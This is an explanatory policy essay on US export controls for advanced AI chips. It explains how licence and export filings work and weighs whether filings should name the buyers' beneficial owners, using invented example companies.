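# Beneficial ownership disclosure for buyers of controlled AI chips

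## What a chip transfer filing records and what a beneficial owner is

Beneficial ownership disclosure means telling a government which people ultimately own or control a company, even if its share register lists other names. Governments have used it mostly against money laundering. For advanced AI chips, the papers a company files with a government when it exports or resells them would name both the buyer and the people who ultimately own or control the buyer. The idea has come up because chips that require US permission to be sent to China have reached it without that permission, through companies in Southeast Asia and the United States whose real owners were unclear.

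### The chips and the rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs American export controls under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which give each kind of controlled goods a code. The most powerful AI chips fall under code 3A090.a, and Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) gives its thresholds. The code covers any chip with a "total processing performance" (TPP) of 4,800 or more. TPP is the number of operations a chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 is also covered if its performance density, roughly TPP per square millimetre of chip, is at least 5.92, so a maker cannot escape control by splitting one big chip into several small ones. Nvidia's H200, a common data-centre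 chip, has a TPP of about 15,800. A second code, 4A090.a, covers servers that contain such chips.

BIS gave its reasons for the controls in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Computing power on this scale can train and run AI models that would help a rival's armed forces and intelligence services. BIS's concerns include weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation.

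The EAR covers three kinds of movement. An export is a shipment out of the United States. A re-export is a shipment of the same goods from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer is a change of user or use within one foreign country. A licence is BIS's permission for any of these. Diversion means sending the goods to a place or user that the rules do not allow.

Whether a seller needs a licence depends on the chip, the country and the buyer. Sellers need one to ship to China or any other country under a US arms embargo, a group BIS calls Country Group D:5. They also need one to ship anywhere else if the buyer or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in one of those countries or in Macau. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* dates this headquarters test to November 2023. The November 2026 rule added Singapore,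 Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there unacceptable. Buyers with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent are exempt from that addition if the seller reports the transaction, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

### One server on its way to a data centre

Suppose an American maker sells a server with eight H200s, about 127,000 TPP in all, to an American distributor. The distributor sells it to Tembusu Servers, a Singapore trading company invented for this example, which sells it to a company that runs a data centre in Johor, Malaysia.

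The first sale produces an invoice and nothing else. No goods leave the country, so nobody files an export paper.

The second sale is an export, and since 19 November 2026 the distributor has needed a licence for it. The application is Form BIS-748P, which applicants submit online. BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 748* contains the instructions, block by block, and BIS (2000) defined the parties:

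- The applicant is the company asking for the licence, here the distributor.
- The purchaser is the party abroad that has agreed to buy, here Tembusu.
- The intermediate consignee is an agent that takes possession only to deliver the goods, such as a freight forwarder.
- The ultimate consignee is the party abroad that actually receives the goods for the stated use.
- The end user is the party that receives and ultimately uses them. The applicant fills in this block only if the end user differs from the ultimate consignee.

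For each foreign party, the applicant enters a name, an address and a telephone or fax number. The applicant must also describe the intended use, and BIS rejects vague answers such as "research". For AI chips, BIS's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 748* also requires the applicant to attach a purchase order or equivalent contract and calculate the shipment's total TPP. BIS generally limits the licence to the quantity on the order.

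If the distributor knows the server is going to Johor, it should enter the data-centre operator as the ultimate consignee. If Tembusu has told the distributor that the server will stay in Singapore, the operator's name will not appear in the filing.

When the server ships, the distributor or its agent files a second document, the Electronic Export Information, in a government database called the Automated Export System. According to BIS's *Part 758*, the Census Bureau uses these records for trade statistics and BIS uses them for export control. They contain the parties' names and addresses and codes for the goods. BIS does not accept an intermediary as the ultimate consignee on a licence application, but these records can list one. The trade regulations in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal rules, treat a foreign reseller as the ultimate consignee when the exporter does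 not know the end user's name and address. If a server went into Tembusu's stock, the record would therefore name Tembusu as the ultimate consignee.

The third sale, from Singapore to Johor, is a re-export. Tembusu applies on the same form, BIS-748P, ticks "Reexport", and enters itself as the original ultimate consignee and the Johor operator as the new one. If the data centre were in Singapore, Tembusu would write "in-country transfer" and give the same country for both. No Electronic Export Information is filed this time because the server is not leaving the United States. Before November 2026, this sale would ordinarily have involved no filing with the US government if no party had a headquarters or parent in an embargoed country.

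After that the server stays where it is and the operator rents out its computing power. For years BIS did not treat such rentals as exports. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, traces that position to a 2009 advisory opinion that BIS reaffirmed in 2014. The November rule narrowed that position. A seller now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre providing more than 12,000,000 TPP (about 95 servers like this one) to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Country Group D:5 or Macau.

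### Where owners come into the forms

In August 2026, BIS's instructions for the licence application included no question about who owns the purchaser, the consignee or the end user. An applicant could volunteer an owner's name in Block 24, a free space for, among other things, "names of parties of interest not disclosed elsewhere", but the instructions did not mention owners specifically.

BIS asks about ownership in some special cases. An applicant sending parts to a ship or aircraft under construction must give the prospective owner's name, business address and nationality, though this covers ownership of the vessel, not of a company. An applicant who wants case-by-case review for chips going to China must list the intended remote users who are in China, Russia or any of six other places, or whose ultimate parent companies are headquartered there. The Affiliates Rule extends blacklisting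 to companies that blacklisted parties own by half or more. Under that rule, applicants selling to such a company had to name the blacklisted owners, state their percentage ownership and explain how they calculated it. BIS suspended the rule in November 2025.

The buyer has its own form, the Statement by Ultimate Consignee and Purchaser (Form BIS-711), which a responsible official of the buyer must sign. Under eCFR's *Statement by Ultimate Consignee and Purchaser*, BIS requires it for certain major military equipment and otherwise only when it chooses to, so few chip buyers will ever see it. The signer describes the use of the goods, the nature of the buyer's business (such as broker, distributor or manufacturer) and the buyer's dealings with the applicant, and promises not to resell the goods against the rules. A false statement can bring a fine or prison. BIS's *Supplement No. 3 to Part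 748* lists the form's required contents, which include nothing about the buyer's owners.

eCFR's *Appendix C to Part 30* lists the ultimate consignee and its type among the fields in the electronic export record. The Census Bureau's regulations also require a related-party flag, which shows whether the American seller or the foreign consignee owns at least 10 percent of the other. The flag would reveal a sale to the seller's own subsidiary, but not the identity of Tembusu's beneficial owners.

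In a January 2026 notice, BIS estimated that a licence application takes 29.7 minutes to complete and an electronic export record takes three (Federal Register, 2026). Tracing a chain of owners through several countries would take longer than either.

Under the November rule, BIS expects chip exporters, data centres and foreign chip factories to investigate their customers and find out whether anyone in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country owns or controls them, even through other companies. The rule also amended the part of the EAR that contains the application instructions. But a duty to find out who owns a customer does not by itself require the seller to name the owner on a form.

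### Five roles that are easy to confuse

Suppose Banyan Holdings owns Tembusu's shares, Casuarina Group owns Banyan, and a Mr Zhao owns Casuarina. All four are invented.

| Role | In the example | Did the August 2026 licence application have a place for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Registered shareholder: the name in the company register | Banyan Holdings | No |
| Ultimate parent company: the company at the top of the chain | Casuarina Group, with headquarters in Singapore | Only for remote users, in some China applications |
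| Beneficial owner: the human being who ultimately owns or controls the company | Mr Zhao, who lives in Shenzhen | No |
| Person with control but no shares | Ms Ong, who lent Tembusu its money and by contract appoints its directors and approves its orders | No |
| End user: whoever puts the server to use | The data-centre operator in Johor | Yes |

Under a definition that covers people who own *or control* a company, Ms Ong is a beneficial owner, as is Mr Zhao. A form that asked only for people holding, say, at least a quarter of the shares would miss her, even if every answer on it were true.

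A buyer's ultimate parent and its beneficial owner can be in different countries. The headquarters test applies to companies, not to the people who own them. If Casuarina really is headquartered in Singapore, Tembusu has no Chinese parent under the wording of the test, even though the man who owns everything lives in Shenzhen. Conversely, a large listed company in Beijing may have a Singapore subsidiary, and so be a Chinese ultimate parent, without any one person owning enough of it to count as a beneficial owner.

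Whether BIS approves a sale can depend heavily on the buyer's parent company. In January 2026, BIS began reviewing sales of the H200 and weaker chips to China case by case, subject to conditions, but it kept a presumption of denial for companies outside China with a Chinese headquarters or parent. BIS could therefore consider an order from a firm in Shenzhen but would be expected to refuse the same order from the firm's Singapore subsidiary.

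The end user may be from a different country than the beneficial owner. A Malaysian-owned data centre might rent most of its machines to a laboratory in Beijing, for example, and the only customers of a Chinese-owned one might be Malaysian banks. Ownership can also change without the hardware moving. If Mr Zhao sold Casuarina, the company names on the old filings would all still be correct.

### Shells, fronts and nominees

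A shell company has no real business, staff or premises. Tembusu would be one if it consisted of a bank account and a postal address at a firm that sets up companies. The Institute for Financial Integrity's *The Ghost in the Shell* (2024) points out that shells have lawful uses. But they are cheap, and when the authorities identify one, its owner can quickly open another, often at the same address. BIS has responded by blacklisting addresses. In June 2024 it added eight in Hong Kong to its Entity List, the list of foreign parties to whom exports need a licence, because companies there had been involved in export-control violations.

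A front company buys on behalf of someone it does not name, and it may also run a real business. For example, an electronics wholesaler with a warehouse and thirty employees might order servers as if for its own stock, but with a client's money and on the client's instructions. An inspector who visited the premises would find nothing odd about them.

A nominee holds shares or a directorship on another person's instructions. For a small yearly fee, a clerk at a company-services firm might be the sole registered shareholder of Tembusu and sign an undated form that lets Mr Zhao take the shares whenever he likes. The register would correctly list the clerk as the legal holder of the shares.

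### Who would use the name

A licence application goes to BIS, which can refuse it. Officials in the receiving country are best placed to see where a server ends up, but they may know less than BIS does. On 1 December 2026 Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament that his government had asked Washington for a list of the companies importing advanced Nvidia chips. "We don't even know who are importing these chips," he said, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). He was asking only for the buyers' names, which would not show who owns those companies.

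Senator Tom Cotton (2025) had already urged the Commerce Department to help Malaysia screen the beneficial owners of its many new data-centre companies. Malaysia would do the checking under that proposal, whereas an extra line on a BIS form would give the owner's name to US officials, and it would go no further unless they passed it on. It is still undecided whether the filing should include the owner's name and, if it did, who would act on it: the seller, the licensing officer in Washington, or a customs officer in Malaysia who does not yet have the buyer's name.

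## The case for leaving ownership to the exporter's checks

At the end of 2026, the United States leaves checks on ownership mainly to the seller. An exporter investigates its buyer, applies for a licence if the rules require one or if it cannot settle its doubts, and otherwise ships. No general filing names the people who own the buyer. This approach rests on the belief that a seller can learn more about a customer than a form can record, and that a seller who faces punishment for a bad sale will investigate.

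### What a seller has to find out

Many restrictions in the EAR apply when a seller has "knowledge" that goods are going to a forbidden user or use. Knowledge includes awareness that this is highly probable, and BIS can infer it from a deliberate effort to avoid the facts, so a distributor gains nothing by telling its sales staff not to ask questions. A wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison.

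BIS also publishes a list of red flags, such as a customer who is reluctant to explain what the goods are for, offers cash for something buyers normally finance, or gives a freight forwarder's address as the final destination. The seller must resolve a red flag before shipping. If it can't, it should hold the goods or apply for a licence. If there are no red flags, it can ordinarily rely on what the customer says.

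That last allowance helps a well-run front company. A careful distributor would worry about a new shell company with no website or trading history, but might not worry about a wholesaler with a warehouse and ten years of ordinary business. The distributor would then have no general duty to verify the wholesaler's answers. Since 2023 BIS has narrowed the allowance for AI chips by requiring licences based on particular facts about who owns a buyer, whether or not anything looks suspicious.

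### Why give the job to the seller

A company that sells servers negotiates the price, checks the buyer's credit, sees which bank account the money comes from, arranges delivery and handles warranty claims. If Tembusu had only ever bought office laptops, then ordered 200 AI servers and paid from a stranger's account in Hong Kong, the distributor would notice before any official did. Governments may have much less information. Malaysian authorities are struggling to enforce their new rules because they lack proper records of the country's chip customers, according to CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026).

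But the seller's advantage shrinks with each resale. In the example, the maker knows its American distributor, the distributor knows Tembusu, and only Tembusu knows the data-centre operator in Johor. Each seller also earns money by going ahead with the sale. The threat of prosecution is supposed to outweigh that incentive, but it probably works better on a large American distributor than on a small trading company in Singapore that can quickly shut down.

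A better argument for the present approach is that a licence requirement keeps the server from shipping while BIS considers the application. The licensing officer can refuse, attach conditions or ask the applicant who owns the buyer. An electronic export record accompanies goods that are already on their way. If it contained a false owner's name, investigators might later use that as evidence, but the chips could be in Shenzhen by then. An agency with few officers may do more good by examining risky sales in advance than by collecting owners' names for every sale.

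Most buyers of AI chips are not smugglers, but a general filing rule would make all of them document their owners, including pension funds and listed companies with thousands of shareholders. A seller doing its own checks can spend ten minutes on a well-known bank and three weeks on an unknown trading company, while a filing rule would require the same information from both.

Some sellers might also stop investigating once a buyer has filled in the ownership box. If Tembusu gave its nominee's name and the company register matched, a distributor could file both and look no further. But BIS could add the box and keep the duty to investigate, so this is more a warning about how to write such a rule than a reason not to have one.

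### The headquarters test

BIS introduced the headquarters test on 17 November 2023. On the same day, it extended its licence requirement for AI chips beyond China and Macau to most of the other countries in its groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which it considers sensitive for reasons such as national security and missile proliferation. Without the test, a Chinese company could have avoided the requirement by buying through a subsidiary in a country outside those groups. BIS gave the example of a cloud provider headquartered in China that operates in such a country. Under the test, a seller needs a licence to supply that provider even if the chips never enter China.

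A seller therefore has to trace shareholdings from the buyer up to its ultimate parent, even for customers with clean records. It does not have to file what it finds, so if the parent is in Singapore or Germany, that information stays in the seller's own records.

In 2025 exporters began to doubt whether the headquarters test was still in force. That January, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for the most powerful chips worldwide. The rule also moved the existing headquarters test for those chips into the same paragraph of the regulations as the new worldwide requirement. In May, under President Trump, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule.

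A year later, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated 31 May, confirmed that the test still applied to subsidiaries in any country outside the United States. BIS reasoned that the test was older than the Diffusion Rule, so the promise not to enforce that rule covered only buyers with no headquarters or ultimate parent in Country Group D:5 or Macau. Until further notice, BIS allowed legitimate data centre operators who were otherwise following the rules to keep using, storing and servicing chips they already had.

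Law firms described this a little differently. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) treats the guidance as resolving an ambiguity. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* focuses more on the industry's assumptions, suggesting that some companies had read the pause too broadly. Trump administration officials disputed whether there had ever been a gap, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. Tech Times puts the possible gap at 18 months, but BIS issued the guidance only about 12 months after announcing that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule.

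Knowing the owners' names would not have prevented this problem. A distributor could have known that its customer belonged to a company in Beijing and shipped anyway, honestly believing that it needed no licence. But export records had no field for the buyer's ultimate parent. If they had included it, BIS could have searched them in June 2026 and found every such sale.

After the guidance, Greenberg Traurig warned exporters that they could not rely on a buyer's physical location alone. Crowell & Moring's alert, republished on Mondaq, recommends rigorous checks on end users, including their ultimate beneficial owners. This is more than the test requires, since the test stops at a company, but it is sensible advice. A holding company may be only a postal address in Singapore, and a seller can hardly judge where its real headquarters is without knowing who runs it.

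### The Affiliates Rule

Companies on the Entity List have had a similar way around the rules. BIS traditionally applied a listing only to the company it named, so a subsidiary, as a separate legal person, could keep buying American goods unless BIS listed it too. The Affiliates Rule ended that on 29 September 2025 for foreign companies at least half owned by listed parties. It also applied to those owned by companies on a BIS list of military end users or by some parties under Treasury sanctions.

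The rule required sellers to add listed owners' stakes together. If one listed company owned 30 percent of a buyer and another owned 20 percent, the buyer fell under the rule even though neither owned half. Shares held through other companies also counted. A single listed owner with 49 percent did not trigger the rule, though BIS told exporters to treat a large minority stake as a warning sign. Control without ownership did not count, so Ms Ong, who controls Tembusu but owns no shares, would not have brought it under the rule even if she had been on the list.

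For AI chips, much of the Affiliates Rule's coverage overlaps with the headquarters test. A subsidiary of a listed company in Shenzhen needs a licence under either. The rule adds most where the buyer has no single Chinese ultimate parent, as in a joint venture split equally between a listed Chinese firm and a Malaysian firm, or where the listed owner is based outside the embargoed countries.

BIS also added Red Flag 29 to its list of warning signs. Under it, an exporter that knew a buyer had a listed owner, but didn't know the size of the stake, had to find out the percentage. If it couldn't, it needed a licence from BIS unless a licence exception covered the sale.

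Red Flag 29 shows what the exporter-led approach can do. Not knowing how much of the buyer listed parties owned counted against the sale, and only the doubtful cases went to the government. When an exporter applied, BIS learned who the listed owners were. But the process began only if the exporter already knew that a listed party was among the owners. If the listed party had hidden behind a nominee, the exporter would have found no match for the nominee's name on the list and had no percentage to calculate.

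The rule was in force for six weeks. The Trump administration agreed to suspend it as part of a trade deal with China announced on 1 November 2025, according to Husch Blackwell's *BIS Suspends “Affiliates Rule” for One Year Following U.S. Agreement with China*. BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) suspended the rule from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension through 10 January 2027. As of early December 2026, the rule was due to return on 11 January unless BIS acted again.

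Exporters need fairly stable rules to build good checks. A distributor that bought ownership data and rewrote its procedures in October 2025 was no longer legally required to do the 50 percent calculation by mid-November, and may need to do it again in the new year. A filing requirement would be just as vulnerable to trade negotiations, but a government that had collected owners' names during the six weeks the 50 percent rule applied would still have them.

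### Customer checks in the January 2026 rule

When BIS began considering sales of the H200 and weaker chips to China in January 2026, it made customer checks a condition of approval. Much of what an applicant must certify is unrelated to ownership. Under the Federal Register notice (2026), the applicant must show that the chips are below the performance limits, report how many it has shipped within the United States, and certify that the sale will not delay orders from American customers.

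Exporters must require the ultimate recipients of the chips to screen their own customers and end users, according to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026). This screening is meant to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely, especially those on US prohibited lists or with ties to foreign militaries. The ordinary bans on military and certain other uses still apply.

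BIS now in effect relies on Chinese data centres to vet the companies that rent their machines, while American exporters vouch for the data centres' procedures. A data centre knows its tenants best, and an exporter in California would struggle to vet them itself. But the data centre also wants their business, and American investigators cannot easily visit to check its work. BIS seems to have recognised the problem, because applicants must also list certain remote users by name. BIS can compare those names with its own intelligence, although the list leaves out the users' human owners.

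### The November 2026 rule

The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is the most demanding version of the exporter-led approach so far. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed the work and wrote the text. Although Treasury contains FinCEN, the bureau that runs the federal database of company owners, the rule does not create a similar database for chip buyers.

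The rule most directly affects Tembusu's region. Previously, a distributor could decide for itself that Tembusu had no Chinese parent and ship without seeking approval. Now it needs a licence to ship to Singapore and the four other countries that BIS added, even if it is sure who owns the buyer, so a BIS officer can question the buyer's ownership before the chips leave. For most sales to Germany or Japan, which have no such country-wide requirement, the seller still judges for itself whether it needs to go to BIS. Smugglers may move their orders to countries outside the five, but the Commerce Department can still add more. BIS has also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with measures such as import restrictions and a lower standing in the US export control system.

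The rule's duty to investigate customers goes further than the headquarters test because it covers ownership or control by "persons" in Country Group D:5 or Macau, and under the EAR "persons" include individuals as well as companies. A careful distributor would therefore have to look for Mr Zhao in Shenzhen even if every company between him and Tembusu were in Singapore.

It is less clear what the distributor should do once it has found Mr Zhao. The duty is part of the new control on data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies. That control, like the older test, depends on where a company has its headquarters, so a human owner in Shenzhen does not by himself trigger either. His ownership would be a good reason to check more carefully where the servers were going and who would use them. Because Tembusu is in Singapore, the distributor would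 need a licence anyway, and it could mention Mr Zhao in the application's free space. If Tembusu were in Germany, the distributor might resolve its doubts and ship without BIS ever seeing his name.

The rule also applies after delivery. Morrison Foerster explains that a data centre needs a licence if it later begins to provide Chinese-headquartered customers with more than the permitted computing power, even if it had no part in the original export. The limit applies to the combined capacity of sites that share work over a network, so an operator cannot avoid it by splitting a customer's job among them. Operators that were already above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. BIS will consider applications case by case, and it exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use.

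These duties add a check that continues after the sale, which the exporter-led approach has mostly lacked. An export filing would identify the owner as of one day, whereas a data-centre operator deals with its customers every month. But the operator has to recognise that a customer is headquartered in China, and a customer that rents computing power can hide behind a shell company just as a chip buyer can.

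### The report for buyers with American parents

To use the November rule's exception for buyers with an American headquarters or ultimate parent, a seller must file a report, which is the closest requirement in force to an ownership filing. BIS publishes the instructions separately on its website, under "Exclusion Note Submission", and warns that they may change.

Whether a seller may use this exception depends on who owns the buyer, and BIS receives a report on the sale as a result. But the seller needs to establish only where a company is headquartered, which it can do without identifying any human owner. The report also concerns the buyers that BIS considers safest. The seller files one for an American cloud company's subsidiary in Johor because of who owns the subsidiary, but to sell to Tembusu it applies for a licence, and in August 2026 the application had no box for ownership.

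The exception also gives a dishonest buyer a reason to put an American company at the top of its ownership chain. People can form a company in the United States quickly and cheaply, and one with a rented address and a plausible name might pass as the ultimate parent. A seller who checked only the address would report the sale and ship without waiting for a licence. BIS could examine the reported sales, but it would need to know who owned the American parent to tell a real company from a shell.

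BIS has combined private checks with reports to the government before. When it tightened controls on chip factories in January 2025, it gave them a procedure for vetting chip designers they had not worked with for long and required them to report on those designers. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) presents these procedures as a response to requests from the public. The rule required factories to presume that an advanced logic chip fell under code 3A090.a unless they could show otherwise. The November 2026 rule leaves fewer ways to rebut this presumption when BIS has not approved or authorised the designer, depending on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based.

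Another precedent is the validated end user programme, under which BIS approves some data-centre operators in advance so that sellers can supply them without a separate licence each time. In the August 2026 regulations, as CustomsMobile reproduces them, an operator and its parent companies and subsidiaries had to be free of ties to military and intelligence end users, and the operator had to report equity interests to BIS. The November rule repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule and may have removed these conditions. Even so, the conditions show that BIS has been willing to ask about ownership when it offers something valuable in return. An operator that wants years of easier supply has a reason to answer fully, and BIS has only a small number of companies to examine.

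### What if the exporter can't find the owners?

Exporters' main complaint about ownership checks is the lack of reliable data. BIS published no list of the companies that the Affiliates Rule covered, so each exporter had to identify them from company registers, commercial databases and buyers' answers. Registers may be out of date or show only the first layer of shareholders, and in Asia the amount of information open to outsiders varies considerably by country. Commercial databases largely repeat the registers. Buyers may lie or refuse to answer, and exporters have no power to demand bank records or question a nominee under oath.

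The 50 percent calculation may require an exporter to identify nearly all of a buyer's shareholders, and then those shareholders' own shareholders, to be sure that listed parties own less than half of the buyer. The headquarters test requires the exporter to find only the top of the ownership chain, which is easier for a normal corporate group but not for one whose owners have taken care to hide it.

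BIS partly answers this in Red Flag 29, under which an exporter that can't establish a listed owner's share should apply for a licence. That is a reasonable way to handle doubt, but it doesn't provide better data. The licensing officer may be looking at the same registers, plus whatever American intelligence agencies know. When BIS extended the suspension of the Affiliates Rule in November 2026, it left companies' comments on the rule for later rulemakings without considering them, so exporters still had no substantive reply more than a year after the rule first took effect.

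Exporters have another chance to comment, because BIS is accepting comments on the November rule until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies comment on the computing threshold and the method for adding up linked data centres. Exporters could also ask BIS to state how far up a chain they must look, which records they may rely on, and what to do about an individual owner in China who has no company there. Without answers, cautious firms may refuse good customers, and careless ones can claim they did what they thought the rule required.

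The complaint also weakens the position of those who make it. If exporters know their customers well enough for the government to rely on their checks, they should usually be able to find out who owns those customers. If they often can't, BIS is relying on checks that the exporters themselves consider unreliable. Requiring the exporter to file ownership information would not fix this, because an exporter can't name an owner it can't find. It might help to require buyers to name their owners and to penalize them for lying, since exporters would then not have to find the owners themselves.

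The November rule has also weakened the argument about paperwork. When exporters could take most customers at their word, a filing that named owners would have required a great deal of new research. Now BIS expects exporters to investigate direct and indirect ownership anyway, at least for links to China and the other embargoed countries. Where an exporter has already traced the owners, a filing would only add the work of writing down the names and sending them to BIS.

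## The case for naming the owners in every filing

An exporter can investigate its own customer, but it can't see what the customer's owner is buying elsewhere through other companies. BIS could see those purchases if every transfer filing named the buyer's owners. It could also check the names before a sale went ahead, and prosecutors could charge a buyer who gave a false name. Nobody seems to have drafted such a requirement, though several proposals come close.

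### The nearest proposals

Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, published by the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), drafted a regulation that would make companies tell BIS about large transfers of AI chips. They estimate that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000. The range is wide because they had to extrapolate from news reports and online listings. They want BIS to collect better data, partly because it had only six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia.

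Under the draft, companies would report changes of ownership or location involving more than 100 items under code 4A090 in any three months, if a foreign company or place was part of the change. The old owner would send BIS the purchase order, if there was one, and a spreadsheet with a row for each item. Each row would give the item's serial number, the dates of the transfer, and the name, address and telephone number of both the new owner and whoever owned or operated the item's destination. Grunewald and Fist adapted the text from a reporting rule for thermal imaging cameras, and they think BIS could adopt the draft with its existing powers and budget. Mitt Romney, then a senator, mentioned a similar idea at a hearing in April 2024.

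The "owner" in this draft is the company that owns the server, so a report on the sale to Tembusu would name Tembusu but not Mr Zhao. However, the draft's definition of an ownership change can include a merger or acquisition that gives a new entity control over the chips. If another company bought Tembusu, BIS might therefore receive a report even if the servers had not moved.

Congress has focused on where the chips are. The Chip Security Act would require a way to verify the location of advanced chips, and in November 2026 it was one of three chip-security bills being considered for the Senate's annual defence bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March, which would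 let the Commerce Department choose among several methods, including periodic inspections and signals from the chip. On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed a slate of bills to restrict chip sales to China, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which relays a Politico report. None of these accounts mentions a duty to name a buyer's beneficial owners.

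A location check could detect that a server had moved from Johor to Shenzhen, but not that a server still in Johor was doing all its work for a hidden owner in Shenzhen.

The closest existing requirement is the list of users that applicants must supply for some sales to China. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), the list must include the users' "ownership/affiliations". That phrase could include a human owner, but the requirement doesn't cover an ordinary buyer in Singapore. Senator Cotton's 2025 request concerned beneficial owners, but it would have left the screening to Malaysia. The proposal to name owners in every filing would combine a database of transfers, like the one in the CNAS paper, with a question about which people ultimately own the buyer.

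### Checking the name before the chips leave

The CNAS reports would be due by the end of the month after the transfer. A distributor that sold servers on 1 March would have until 30 April to report the sale, which is soon enough for a database but too late to stop the shipment. Screening works only if BIS has the owner's name before the servers ship. For Singapore and the four other countries that BIS added in November 2026, exporters already have to apply for a licence before shipping, so BIS would only need to add a question about ownership to the application.

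With the owner's name, a licensing officer could search for the owner's record. BIS has an Information Triage Unit, whose main job, according to Grunewald and Fist, is to supply intelligence for licence reviews. A search for Tembusu may find nothing if the company was formed last spring, but a search for Mr Zhao might show that he used to run a company on the Entity List, or that he sits on the board of a military supplier. Either fact would justify more questions, though neither would prove that he planned to divert the servers, and the servers would still be in a California warehouse while he answered.

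Megaspeed, a Singapore company, is the best-known buyer whose ownership raised such questions late. According to *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a report for the research group C4ADS, it imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025 and has a web of ultimate beneficial owners who may have ties to China. *The ‘Red Flags’ Behind Nvidia Customer Megaspeed* (Ganguly, 2026) used corporate records to connect the company to past Chinese state investment. Both investigations appeared after the hardware had shipped. If the US government had required a declaration of ownership in 2022, Megaspeed would have had to either disclose its owners or lie about them before receiving its first servers. It is less certain that BIS would have acted on a true answer, since past state investment is not in itself a reason to refuse a sale.

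Screening can also find only people who are already in American officials' records. If Mr Zhao is not in those records, or if his cousin holds the shares for him, the officer will see an unfamiliar name and probably move on.

### Finding purchases with the same owner

Grunewald and Fist report that Chinese chip sellers have told journalists they buy through several distributors and use overseas shell companies. Suppose Mr Zhao owns six companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, and each orders 20 eight-chip servers from a different distributor. Each distributor sees a modest order from a small company and has no way of knowing about the other five, because its competitors are unlikely to share their customer lists. Together the six companies have bought 120 servers, or 960 chips.

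BIS would receive all six applications, but under six different names. If each one also named Mr Zhao, BIS could link them with a simple search. No exporter could do this on its own, however careful, so linking applications is a stronger reason for a filing than screening is. The search would work even if Mr Zhao weren't on anyone's list. It would also still be useful after a sale, because BIS could discover the pattern after the second order and hold up the other four.

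The CNAS draft would need some changes to work this way. It doesn't specify whether the threshold of 100 items applies to each seller's total or to each buyer's. If BIS counted by buyer, all six of Mr Zhao's orders would fall below it. Grunewald and Fist themselves put the low end of sales by smuggling vendors in China at about 17 chips a month, or roughly two servers. To catch people who split their orders, the filing requirement would have to start at a single server, or a handful, and honest sellers would have to file far more often.

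An owner's name can also stay the same when a company's name changes. Haslam (2026), in *Two Californian Nvidia AI chip customers are really Chinese-owned*, reports that one of the two customers took a new name after the US government blacklisted its Chinese parent. Searching by owner would find the company under its new name, which a search for the old name would miss. Stanciuc (2026), in *US blacklists Megaspeed*, reports that the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six affiliates on the Entity List in November 2026. Officials have to identify affiliates before they can list them. Ownership filings would give them a starting list and might help them notice when the same people opened another affiliate.

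Naming the owners only works if BIS can tell people apart. Thousands of people share common Chinese names, and one person's name may have several spellings in English. A Mr Zhao from Shenzhen might be Mr Chiu on his Hong Kong papers. A name without a date of birth and a passport number would produce false matches and missed ones.

Serial numbers would make the links more useful. If investigators found one of Tembusu's servers in Shenzhen, they could look up its last reported owner in the CNAS database. If the database also listed beneficial owners, they could find the other servers that Mr Zhao's companies had bought and inspect those next.

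### Charging someone who gives a false name

Chip diversion is hard to prove. Investigators have to trace the goods, but Chinese law and an agreement between the US and Chinese governments reportedly restrict what BIS can do inside China. In a criminal case, prosecutors also have to show that the exporter broke the rules wilfully. Grunewald and Fist write that BIS can impose civil penalties without proving knowledge, but is reportedly reluctant to do so.

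Most of the evidence that an ownership statement was false would be outside China. Suppose Tembusu named the clerk at the company-services firm as its owner. Investigators might find the undated share transfer form in the firm's safe and Mr Zhao's payments in the records of a Singapore bank. They would then have much of their case without locating any servers.

They would still have to prove that the person who signed the statement knew it was false. A director could claim to have misunderstood what "beneficial owner" meant, and some directors would be telling the truth. Plain questions leave less room for this. "Does any shareholder hold shares for somebody else?" has a yes or no answer, and a director who has seen the undated form and answers no can't easily claim to have misunderstood the question.

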